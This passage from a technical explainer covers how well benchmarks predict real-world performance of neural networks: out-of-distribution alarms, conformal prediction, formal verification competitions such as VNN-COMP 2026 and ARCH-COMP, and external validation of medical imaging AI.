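| Familiar | 99,900 | 4,995 | 94,905 |
| Total | 100,000 | 5,075 | 94,925 |

Only 80 of the 5,075 alarms are real, or about 1.6%. On a benchmark with equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, 94% of the same detector's alarms would be real. For half of its alarms to be real in use, the detector would have to make the same 80 detections but flag only 80 familiar inputs. It would then be accepting 99.92% of familiar inputs instead of 95%.

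A system that reacted to single images from a camera taking ten a second would raise a false alarm about every two seconds. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that false alarms cause needless shutdowns or lead operators to ignore alerts. Requiring several alarms in a row would remove only the isolated ones.

Some alarms on familiar inputs are useful, because the network may be wrong about those inputs too. The table records only whether an input was familiar, so it can't show how many of these alarms are useful.

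### Scoring both kinds of error together

Researchers usually run separate tests of whether a network can identify its own mistakes and whether it can identify unfamiliar inputs. The network that does best on one test may not do best on the other. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one training method made it easier to detect handwritten digits as unfamiliar, but made the network's confidence a poorer guide to its mistakes on familiar pictures.

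They therefore test on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The system accepts an output only if the input's familiarity score and the output's confidence score each pass their own threshold. Accepting a mistake or an unfamiliar input counts as an error. Their version of AURC uses the lowest risk that any pair of thresholds achieves at each level of coverage. A second measure, DS-F1, is the best F1 score over all pairs.

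The table compares confidence alone with the best of 18 ways to add a second score. "Similar" unfamiliar sets contain new classes that resemble the familiar ones, while "different" sets include textures and, for CIFAR-100, handwritten digits.

| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | AURC, confidence alone | Lowest AURC with a second score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Similar | 0.203 | 0.196 | 3% |
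| CIFAR-100 | Different | 0.368 | 0.313 | 15% |
| ImageNet | Similar | 0.241 | 0.226 | 6% |
| ImageNet | Different | 0.098 | 0.077 | 21% |

Adding a second score helps noticeably with clearly different inputs but only slightly with similar ones. These gains are optimistic estimates. Adding a second score can't worsen the measure, because its thresholds are chosen using the test results, and no single second score is best in all four rows. The mix of familiar and unfamiliar images is also unrealistic, since one of the unfamiliar sets for ImageNet has 49,000 images, about as many as ImageNet's own test set.

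In a separate, fairer test, Li, Sha and colleagues chose thresholds using CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar set and then tried them on handwritten digits. Using both thresholds still helped, giving an F1 score of 26.0 out of 100, compared with 24.4 for confidence alone and 24.9 for familiarity alone. The best thresholds for the digits would have given 31.9. The chosen confidence threshold was 0.927, far from the best value of 0.371.

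When unfamiliar inputs resembled familiar ones, better training helped more than adding a second score. On CIFAR-100 with similar unfamiliar images, a training recipe called SURE+ reduced the AURC by 14%, from 0.202 to 0.173, using confidence alone. It also raised accuracy from 77.3% to 81.7%, so part of the gain comes from making fewer mistakes.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single output with a set of possible outputs that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It works with any network and needs no retraining. The common version, split conformal prediction, uses $n$ labelled calibration cases that were not part of training. For each case it computes a score that is high when the network gives the true label a low probability, for instance one minus that probability. The threshold $\hat q$ is the $k$-th smallest score, where

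$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

and $\alpha$ is the permitted share of sets without the right label. The prediction set for a new input contains every label whose score is at most $\hat q$.

With 99 calibration cases and an $\alpha$ of 0.1, $k$ is 90. If the 90th smallest score is 0.7, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 30%. Suppose a network gives a road sign a 55% probability of being No Entry, 35% Stop and 10% a speed limit. The set then contains No Entry and Stop. A system could treat any set with more than one label as a reason to use its fallback.

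The guarantee follows from how the scores rank. If the new case is exchangeable with the 99 calibration cases, meaning that every order of the 100 cases is equally likely, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The guarantee holds even for a bad network, although a bad network will produce large sets.

The 90% is an average over cases. If low sun affects 1% of encounters, a method that covers 91% of ordinary encounters and none in low sun still averages just over 90% coverage. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) makes the same point about a method that covers familiar samples but systematically fails on unseen ones. The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets, so coverage from any one set can fall below the target, as *Scaling Full Conformal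 Image Classifiers* (2026) notes.

Distribution shift removes the guarantee, because new cases are no longer exchangeable with the calibration cases. In *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, Sharma and Dutta (2026) set thresholds on ImageNet photographs for three networks that match images to written labels, then tested the networks on sketches. Average coverage fell from the 90% target to about 86%, but coverage was below 70% for 10–12% of the classes, which sampling error alone would almost never produce, and zero for the worst classes.

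Setting a separate threshold for each class helped on photographs but hardly at all on sketches. A class's accuracy, confidence and coverage on photographs were only weakly correlated with its coverage on sketches (0.06 to 0.19), so they could not be used to identify the classes at risk. Raising the coverage target to 99.9% increased coverage of one network's worst class to only 31%, even though the prediction sets contained an average of 453 of the 1,000 labels. Thresholds based on labelled sketches raised the worst class's coverage to about 75%, but a developer can collect labelled sketches only after learning that the network will encounter sketches.

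In *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025) apply conformal prediction to boxes instead of labels. The later stages of a landing system need the whole runway inside the detected box, so the researchers move each side outwards by a margin learned from calibration images. They allow each side to fall short in 7.5% of cases, so at least one of the four sides falls short in at most 30% of cases.

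The enlarged boxes contained the whole runway in 73.9% to 77.1% of cases, against a target of 70%. The experiment also showed a weakness in mean average precision, the usual metric. One detector scored 96.9 out of 100, but only 0.8 when a correct box had to contain the entire runway. Enlarging the boxes raised that score to 56.9.

A landing system would need a target far above 70%, and a stricter target requires more data. Allowing only one failure in 10,000 with the same four-sided method would require at least 39,999 calibration cases, because with fewer the formula gives a rank beyond the largest score. Adding a margin also cannot help when the network draws no box.

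### When the unfamiliar inputs are unknown

No detector can be reliable for every possible kind of unfamiliar input. Fang (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, proves that detection is impossible to learn in several settings and gives conditions under which it is possible. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) shows that detection can be unlearnable even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. The positive results depend on assumptions about what the unfamiliar inputs are like, and choosing the unfamiliar datasets for a benchmark involves the same kind of assumption.

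A high detection rate on five unfamiliar datasets therefore puts no statistical limit on the failure rate for a sixth. The earlier bound for failure-free testing requires test cases drawn from the operational profile, and nobody can sample inputs that no one has anticipated. Testing on a kind of input left out of all tuning, as Li, Sha and colleagues did with handwritten digits, at least shows how sensitive the thresholds are.

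Engineers can establish more about familiar inputs with the same benchmark. If its cases are independent and occur in realistic proportions, engineers can statistically bound the false-alarm rate, the selective risk at a fixed threshold, and the calibration error in the range of confidence where the system acts. They can also measure how reliably the system detects a hazard they can name and reproduce, such as de-icing fluid on the lens, and set a separate requirement for it.

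For everything else, a cautious safety calculation can assume that the detector misses every unfamiliar input and that the network then fails. The frequency of such inputs is then their contribution to the failure probability. Showing that they occur in fewer than one in 10,000 taxiway encounters would take about 30,000 recorded encounters with no unfamiliar input. People would need to check the recordings for anything unlike the training images. The result would apply to the airports and seasons in the recordings.

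## What do formal verification benchmarks prove?

Formal verification can show that a failure is impossible for every input in a defined set, whereas testing a network on any number of encounters, even thirty thousand without a failure, can only show that failures are rare. Its benchmarks consist of queries, each of which specifies a network $f$, an input set $X$ and a set of forbidden outputs $U$. A verification tool tries to determine whether any input in $X$ produces an output in $U$. It either proves that none does, finds an input that does (a counterexample), or stops without an answer, often because it runs out of time.

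### A query solved by hand

Suppose a tiny network turns two sensor readings, $x_1$ and $x_2$, into a steering angle $y$ in degrees:

$$h_1=\max(0,\,x_1+x_2),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,x_1-x_2),\qquad y=h_1+h_2$$

Each reading can be anything from −1 to 1, and the requirement forbids angles of 2.5 degrees or more.

The simplest method, interval bounds, follows the range of possible values through the network. The sum and the difference of the readings both lie between −2 and 2, so $h_1$ and $h_2$ lie between 0 and 2, and $y$ lies between 0 and 4. That range includes forbidden angles, but the network may be unable to produce them. Interval bounds ignore the connection between $h_1$ and $h_2$, which cannot both be 2 because $h_1$ reaches 2 only when $x_2$ is 1 and $h_2$ reaches 2 only when $x_2$ is −1.

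Linear bounds preserve some of it. Between −2 and 2, $\max(0,z)$ is never above the straight line $z/2+1$, so

$$y\le\Bigl(\tfrac{x_1+x_2}{2}+1\Bigr)+\Bigl(\tfrac{x_1-x_2}{2}+1\Bigr)=x_1+2\le 3$$

The two $x_2$ terms cancel, which lowers the bound from 4 to 3. That is still too high to prove the requirement.

Branch and bound completes the verification by splitting the problem into cases. A ReLU neuron is either off and outputs 0, or on and outputs its sum unchanged. In each case, the formula for $y$ becomes simpler.

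| Case | Formula for $y$ | Highest possible angle |
|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ off | $h_2$ | 2 |
| $h_1$ on, $h_2$ off | $x_1+x_2$ | 2 |
| Both on | $2x_1$ | 2 |

No case reaches 2.5, so the requirement holds for every possible pair of readings. The first case didn't need a second split, because its bound was already low enough. If the limit had been 1.5 degrees, the readings 1 and 0 would have been a counterexample, since they give an angle of 2 degrees.

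### Why the problem is hard

A network with $n$ ReLU neurons can have up to $2^n$ cases to check, or about $2\times10^{90}$ for 300 neurons. Verification tools rule out most cases without examining them one by one, but no known method can do this quickly for every network.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that the problem is NP-complete by building logic puzzles out of neurons. Each puzzle is a list of conditions of the form "at least one of these three statements is true", and the solver must find a way to satisfy them all. If a true statement is 1 and a false one is 0, the following expression checks one condition:

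$$1-\max\bigl(0,\;1-(q_1+q_2+q_3)\bigr)$$

It equals 1 if any of the three statements is true and 0 if all are false. A tool that answered every verification query quickly could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, which no known algorithm can do.

Trained networks are often easier to verify than the worst case. In Katz and colleagues' tests on aircraft networks with 300 neurons, splitting about 10% of the neurons into on and off cases was often enough for tighter bounds to determine whether each of the others was on or off.

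### Collision avoidance with ACAS Xu

Those aircraft networks came from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had stored the right advice for each situation in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concern that it would take up too much memory on certified aircraft hardware. They trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes.

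Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle to it, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The system chooses one of the 45 networks based on the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak or strong turns to the left or right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

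Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network can still give bad advice on inputs between the tested ones. Katz and colleagues therefore wrote ten properties that the networks should satisfy. One is that if an intruder is near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn. In the query for this property, the input set contains every combination of the five inputs that fits this description, and the forbidden outputs are those in which any other advice has the lowest score.

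| Property | Result in 2017 | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Strong right turn when a near intruder approaches from the left | Proved | 5.4 hours |
| "Clear of conflict" scores below a fixed threshold when a distant intruder is much slower | Proved for 41 networks, timed out for 4 | 4.6 days in total |
| No strong turn when vertical separation is large | Timed out | – |
| After a weak left turn with large vertical separation, only "clear of conflict" or another weak left | Counterexample | 11.1 hours |

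The counterexample in the last row was a real fault, because the network's advice differed from the original table. Another property, which failed on 35 networks, required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst advice when the intruder is distant and slow. The networks' behaviour was acceptable because they have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice, so the fault was in the written requirement. A proof that a network meets a badly written requirement would be just as misleading.

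The benchmark now checks four of the properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 queries. Tools have 116 seconds per query. In 2026, three tools solved all 186, proving the property in 139 and finding a counterexample in 47. One of them, PyRAT, needed less than three seconds for each of the first 45 queries. Faster hardware explains some of the improvement since 2017, but better methods must also have contributed.

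### The 2026 competition

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of 13 tools in an annual competition for verification tools. The main track had 3,373 queries in 24 benchmarks, and each tool ran on rented computers of equal cost.

A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, gets nothing if it gives no answer, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers then scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scores 100. With 24 benchmarks, the maximum total is 2,400.

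| Tool | Score | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Wrong answers or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| Bright | 1,000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 |
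| n2v | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| ACT | 650.3 | 799 | 759 | 10 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 2 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 0 | 955 |

The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors, and solved 94% of the queries. It also won in 2025, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT (Kaulen, Ladner et al., *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, is a new verifier that its developers built in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, looks for counterexamples and computes bounds but never splits a query into cases. It still solved 46% of the queries, so nearly half of them don't need the advanced methods.

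Most of Agate's 955 errors were less serious than they look. A late bug made its counterexamples invalid, and the rules penalise a claimed violation without a valid counterexample. A false proof would be far more dangerous in a safety assessment, because engineers would rely on it. It is also harder to catch. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once, but the competition doesn't yet require tools to produce proofs that others can check. When tools disagree, the organisers accept a proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample, so "proved" in the table means only that nobody refuted the answer.

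SobolBox searches for a network's highest and lowest outputs and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer acknowledges that such answers are not sound proofs, yet the tool received full marks on two benchmarks.

ACT's result on the vision transformer benchmark is also suspect. ACT reported proofs for all 200 queries, while the next best tool reported 123. On a benchmark of more conventional image networks, ACT solved only 24.5% of the queries, compared with 80% for α,β-CROWN. The transformer benchmark excludes images for which an attack found a counterexample, and its creators warn that it may therefore fail to expose unsound tools. The competition results don't show whether ACT found a much better method for transformers or whether some of its proofs are wrong.

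Some benchmarks test the verification tools themselves. One, based on the same kind of logic puzzle as the proof above, has 50 queries with a known counterexample and 50 without one. Another, SoundnessBench, includes counterexamples designed to be hard for standard attacks to find. Of the 60 queries in SoundnessBench, α,β-CROWN solved 59 and got one wrong, while NeuralSAT got eight wrong. Passing such tests is good evidence that a tool is reliable, but like any software test, they can miss errors.

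### Rounding errors

Even a correct proof may not apply to the network that runs in an aircraft. Most proofs treat a network's values as exact numbers, whereas computers round them. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 leaves it unchanged. A computer that calculates

$$(100{,}000{,}000+1)-100{,}000{,}000$$

from left to right therefore gets 0, but it gets 1 if it does the subtraction first. If a requirement forbids outputs above 0.5, the same input is a counterexample on one computer and harmless on another.

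Earlier competitions allowed for rounding by accepting counterexamples that slightly missed the stated limits. A proof of the original property and a counterexample to the relaxed one could therefore both count as correct, even though the two answers contradicted each other. The 2026 rules require a counterexample's input to satisfy its limits exactly, and the organisers run it through the network with a fixed version of the software. If the output is forbidden, the counterexample stands. If the output misses the forbidden set by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result doesn't count against tools that reported a proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, because even the reference calculation involves rounding.

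Rounding can also hide a dangerous output from a verification tool. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect the order or precision of a computer's calculations and change their behaviour in response. Every verification tool they tested was vulnerable. Because these networks were designed to deceive, the result matters most when a developer doesn't trust a network's supplier. In an ordinary network, rounding is more likely to cause trouble when outputs come very close to the forbidden set. Engineers could guard against this by proving the property with a margin larger than the possible rounding error, but they would first have to establish how large that error can be.

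Another remedy is to verify the program code that actually runs. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) examines this approach and notes that specialised tools can prove robustness for networks with more than a million neurons, but that general software verifiers don't scale well to large networks. Developers then have to choose between proving properties of an idealised network and testing the real one.

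### How far the proofs are from deployed networks

The competition's image benchmarks are much simpler than the tasks they represent.

| Benchmark | Network | Changes the input set allows | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers | Two or three layers, up to 76,000 parameters | Up to 1/255 in each colour value | 123 of 200 |
| Object detection | YOLOv2 with a much smaller core, images of 52 × 52 pixels | Small changes to the pixels | 66 of 72 |
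| Camera motion | Small convolutional networks | Movement of about 0.00001 metres or rotation of about 0.00025 degrees | 99 of 100 |
| Traffic signs | Networks with mostly binary weights, up to 1.8 million parameters | Changes of up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 in each pixel value | 36 of 45 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million parameters | Changes to anything from one pixel to all 150,528 values | 18 of 18 |

The transformers correctly classify only about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images. The object-detection property requires at least one box to identify the right object with enough confidence, but it allows extra boxes around objects that aren't there.

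The camera-motion proofs cover a movement of a hundred-thousandth of a metre, which an aircraft taxiing at 30 knots travels in less than a microsecond. This is almost none of the movement between two images. Even so, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in six of the 100 queries. Some of these may be images that no camera could take, because the benchmark records the lowest and highest value of each pixel during the movement, and the tool can combine values from different camera positions.

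On the traffic-sign benchmark, tools have found counterexamples for all 36 solved queries and have not proved any property. Two of the three networks correctly classify more than 95% of ordinary German signs, so high accuracy is again weak evidence about worst-case behavior.

The VGG-16 results show that verifiers can sometimes handle a large network. A query also becomes harder when the input set lets more neurons switch on or off, and when the network contains operations more complicated than ReLU. Still, the National Academies judged in 2025 that verification methods were orders of magnitude behind the best perception networks, and the 2026 benchmarks don't suggest this gap has closed.

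### Certified accuracy

Researchers often summarise robustness proofs as certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a tool proves that no alteration within a stated limit changes the answer. Ladner and colleagues report certified accuracy for six networks trained to make such proofs easier. The verification tool α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network.

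| Dataset and limit | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

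At a perturbation limit of 8/255, the better CIFAR-10 network classifies 57.2% of ordinary images correctly but has a certified accuracy of only 35.5%. The best network on RobustBench has a robust accuracy of 75.28% at the same limit, but that figure comes from attacks, which give an upper bound rather than a proof.

About 5% of the queries (2,994 of 60,000) timed out. An image whose query timed out may or may not be robust, which makes some comparisons uncertain. The wide network at 2/255 has a lower certified accuracy than the narrower one, but if all the unresolved images are robust, its true robustness is 74.6% and the narrower network's is 72.6%. These results therefore don't show which of the two is more robust.

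Certified accuracy combines proofs with ordinary sampling. Each proof covers every permitted alteration of one image, but the 35.5% is a proportion of 10,000 sampled images. Sampling error alone makes it uncertain by about ±0.9 percentage points. It would also change if the network were used on a different mix of images, as ordinary accuracy would. Even with a certified accuracy of 100% on the test set, the network could misclassify the next image or fail to be robust on it.

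The proof of the ACAS Xu property about an intruder approaching from the left covers every input in the defined region. It therefore holds however often such encounters occur, and engineers don't need an operational profile to interpret it. Another benchmark in the competition checks control networks over their entire bounded range of states. Of its 12 queries, tools proved six and found counterexamples for the other six. Complete coverage is feasible because these networks have only two to six inputs, each with a clear physical meaning. An image network has thousands of inputs, and most combinations of pixel values don't depict anything.

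### Networks that control physical systems

A proof that ACAS Xu gives the expected advice doesn't show that an aircraft following that advice will avoid a collision. That also depends on how the aircraft moves and what the network advises next. ARCH-COMP, a separate friendly competition, covers such closed-loop systems. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) applied four tools to 12 benchmarks in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*.

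The tools start with a set of possible initial states. They bound the network's output over that set, use equations of motion to bound where the system can be at the next step, and repeat. Each step usually overestimates the set slightly, and after many steps the set can become so large that it includes unsafe states the real system would never reach.

In the simplest benchmark, a network with five layers of 20 neurons controls a car's speed when the car ahead brakes suddenly. All four tools proved that the car keeps a safe distance for the next five seconds, and each took at most 3.2 seconds. The spacecraft docking benchmark remains unsolved. Simulations suggest that its controller works, but the calculated set of states grows too large for a proof. One tool succeeded only after halving the range of initial speeds in each direction.

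The benchmark closest to ACAS Xu is VerticalCAS, in which networks tell a pilot to climb or descend. The aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet above an intruder, descending towards it. It must stay more than 100 feet above or below the intruder at each of the next ten one-second steps. The result depends on the speed of descent and how hard the pilot responds to the advice.

| Initial descent, feet per second | Pilot makes a middling response | Pilot makes the worst permitted response |
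|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | Proved | Proved |
| 22.5 | Proved | Violated |
| 25.5 | Violated | Violated |
| 28.5 | Violated | Violated |

The networks fail in five of eight cases, but four of these failures are unavoidable. At 25.5 feet per second, an aircraft that starts 129 feet above the intruder is 99.5 feet above it after two seconds, even if the pilot immediately uses the strongest acceleration the benchmark permits. At 28.5 feet per second, it gets even closer. A violation also doesn't necessarily mean a near collision, because the benchmark checks only vertical distance, and after ten seconds the aircraft are still 15 seconds from losing horizontal separation.

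The proof also depends on the model of the rest of the system. In a benchmark where a network controls a pendulum, three tools proved that the pendulum stays within the required angles. The fourth, immrax, found a violation. It assumes that the network adjusts its output continuously, whereas the benchmark specifies an adjustment every 0.05 seconds. Each result is correct under its own timing assumption, so engineers would have to check which assumption matches the real controller.

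Sasaki and colleagues note that the networks have at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers. None of these controllers works directly from camera images. The set of solved problems hardly changed from 2025, although one tool became much faster.

### Writing weather as an input set

To verify a neural network that processes camera images, someone has to define the set of inputs in terms of pixels. That is easy for "every colour value changes by at most 1/255" but not for "a pedestrian is crossing in the rain". The National Academies point out that changes such as weather often can't be described as simple alterations to an image, and that these changes matter more than deliberate attacks in most safety applications. This is a serious objection to relying on robustness proofs, since a network could have a certified accuracy of 100% and still miss every pedestrian in the rain.

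One response is to connect the network under test to a generative model, a network that produces images from a few numbers, and treat the two as a single network. The input set then consists of ranges for those numbers, which can represent things such as an aircraft's position and the appearance of its surroundings. Three of the competition's benchmarks use this approach.

- In the first, a generator distorts handwritten digits by slanting them, and a classifier must still recognise them. Six tools solved all 72 queries, with 64 proofs and eight counterexamples.
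- Another concerns a camera-based controller that steers a taxiing aircraft. The inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two numbers that control the surroundings. Nine tools solved all 60 queries and proved 59. The property is that the controller stays close to a simpler linear formula, so a separate argument would have to show that the formula steers safely.
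- In the third, a generator draws a vehicle at a chosen distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the image. The best tools proved eight of the 21 properties and found 12 counterexamples. A counterexample could mean that the estimate is wrong or that the generator drew the vehicle in the wrong place.

With this approach, engineers can prove properties they care about, but only for images the generator can produce. They would therefore have to compare its images with recordings from real use to show how rare other scenes are, just as they would for inputs unlike the training data.

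## Do medical benchmark scores predict results in clinical use?

A medical network's test scores sometimes predict well how it will perform when doctors and patients use it. In other cases, a model that scored nearly perfectly when tested alone gave its users no benefit. Researchers can make this comparison because doctors often learn later whether a diagnosis was right.

### What an alarm means

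Doctors call recall "sensitivity" and precision "positive predictive value" (PPV), which here means the share of flagged patients who have the disease. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom a test clears. Like the share of real alarms about unfamiliar inputs, PPV depends on how common the target is. The formula uses the sensitivity $Se$, the specificity $Sp$ and the prevalence $\pi$, the share of all patients who have the disease:

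$$\text{PPV}=\frac{Se\,\pi}{Se\,\pi+(1-Sp)(1-\pi)}$$

In *Finding Holes*, Szolnoky, Blilie and colleagues (2026) tested a network that searches prostate biopsies for cribriform growth, a sieve-like pattern of cancer cells. Detecting this pattern matters because monitoring alone is not appropriate for patients who have it. On slides from three laboratories that had supplied no training data, the network had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. The pattern was present in 35% of those slides, but in practice its prevalence ranges from about 4% in one common lower-grade group to 21% in higher-grade tumours. The table applies the same sensitivity and specificity to 1,000 slides at each prevalence.

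| Prevalence | Flagged slides with the pattern | Flagged slides without it | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% (test set) | 315 of 350 | 195 of 650 | 62% |
| 21% | 189 of 210 | 237 of 790 | 44% |
| 4% | 36 of 40 | 288 of 960 | 11% |

In the last group, eight out of nine alarms would be false, so a pathologist who had learned from the test set to trust most alarms would usually be misled. The network could still help rule out the pattern in this group, because more than 99% of the slides it did not flag would be free of it.

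### New hospitals and new scanners

These calculations are accurate only if sensitivity and specificity stay the same from place to place, but these rates often vary. Researchers check this by external validation, testing a network on data from a hospital that supplied none of its training data. The prostate network did noticeably worse on such data, and in different ways at different laboratories.

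| Source of the slides | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories or scanners used in training | 0.97 | 92% | 93% |
| Aichi, Japan | 0.92 | 100% | 49% |
| Lodz, Poland | 0.89 | 89% | 67% |
| Synlab, Switzerland | 0.95 | 73% | 96% |

The high AUCs in Japan and Switzerland show that the network's scores separated the two kinds of slide well, but its fixed threshold seems to have been too low for the Japanese slides and too high for the Swiss ones. The Swiss figure is uncertain because only 11 of those slides contained the pattern, and the network found it in eight. Szolnoky and colleagues describe the network as performing at the level of a pathologist, based on a comparison with nine experts on slides from a familiar source. They acknowledge that this comparison may overestimate its performance.

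Mammography has the same problem with thresholds. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial network on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme. The network scores each mammogram from 0 to 100. They first used one threshold for all three makes of machine, then the best threshold for each make.

| Machine | Sensitivity and specificity, shared threshold of 23 | Sensitivity and specificity, own threshold |
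|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 90.5%, 76.9% | 87.8%, 87.6% (threshold 37) |
| GE | 90.5%, 77.6% | 90.5%, 83.1% (threshold 30) |
| Philips | 65.7%, 95.4% | 77.1%, 92.0% (threshold 16) |

An executive at the manufacturer said the training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. That would explain the poor result on Philips images, but that group included only 35 cancers, so the true sensitivity at the shared threshold could be anywhere from 48% to 81%. The figures in the last column are also biased upward, because Blum and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same images they used to measure performance.

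In *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, three AI systems did better on images from Philips machines than on images from GE machines. Applying a threshold set on GE images to Philips images increased one system's detections by 33% and its false positives by 442%.

Even a locally chosen threshold can become unsuitable when the imaging equipment changes. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a British programme where the vendor's threshold would have called back 48.3% of women for further tests. Local calibration cut this to 13.0%. A software upgrade on the mammography machines then roughly tripled the rate, although the network was unchanged.

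Reviews suggest that models usually lose some accuracy at new sites, but the size of the loss varies a lot. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) found external validation in only 27 of 78 studies, with a median drop in accuracy of 6.4 percentage points. In *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, all six networks did worse on external data. One lost about one percentage point of accuracy, while another kept its sensitivity but its specificity fell from 94% to 70% on older trauma patients.

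Some networks score about as well on external data as on internal data. Raikhelkar, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *An artificial intelligence model to detect abnormal ejection fraction*, trained a network to recognise weak heart function from chest scans. Its AUC was 0.786 at the hospital that supplied the training data and 0.762 at a second one, though both are in New York and belong to the same hospital group. *Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma* reviews three studies of this eye cancer in which external scores were about as good as internal ones or better. In one, the AUC rose from 0.864 to 0.931, possibly because the two groups of patients differed, so external testing can make a network look better as well as worse.

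### Differences between groups of patients

A network can match radiologists on average and still miss disease more often in some groups than in others. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied CheXzero, a model trained on chest X-rays and their written reports. For three conditions, its AUC was between 0.917 and 0.938, comparable to radiologists or better. But the rate at which it missed disease varied more between groups than the radiologists' rate did. It was more likely to label ill patients healthy if they were women, Black or aged 18 to 40.

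On a large Spanish dataset, the miss rates for men and women differed by more than five percentage points for 31 of 48 findings. The largest difference, 24.1 points, came from only 102 cases, so the ranking of individual findings is not very reliable.

In another dataset, the groups with more missed disease also had fewer false alarms. This suggests that part of the problem is again the threshold, which is too high for some groups and too low for others. Separate thresholds could make the miss rates more equal, but they would cause more false alarms in the groups that the model now underdiagnoses. Only 11 of the 78 fetal ultrasound studies checked for such gaps, and five of those found significant gaps of more than five points.

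### The Swedish mammography trial

In test sets made from old mammograms, the "correct" label partly depends on the radiologists who first read them, because women they cleared usually had no biopsy. External validation doesn't remove this weakness. If a network flags a tumour that the radiologists overlooked and that causes no symptoms during follow-up, the flag counts as a false alarm. A test set also can't show whether radiologists would act on the network's output, or whether patients would benefit if they did.

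*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a randomised trial of screening with and without AI in 105,934 Swedish women. Without AI, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, a network called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and helped radiologists find suspicious areas. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one read the rest.

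| Result | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The detection rates in the first row come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, which also reports that AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

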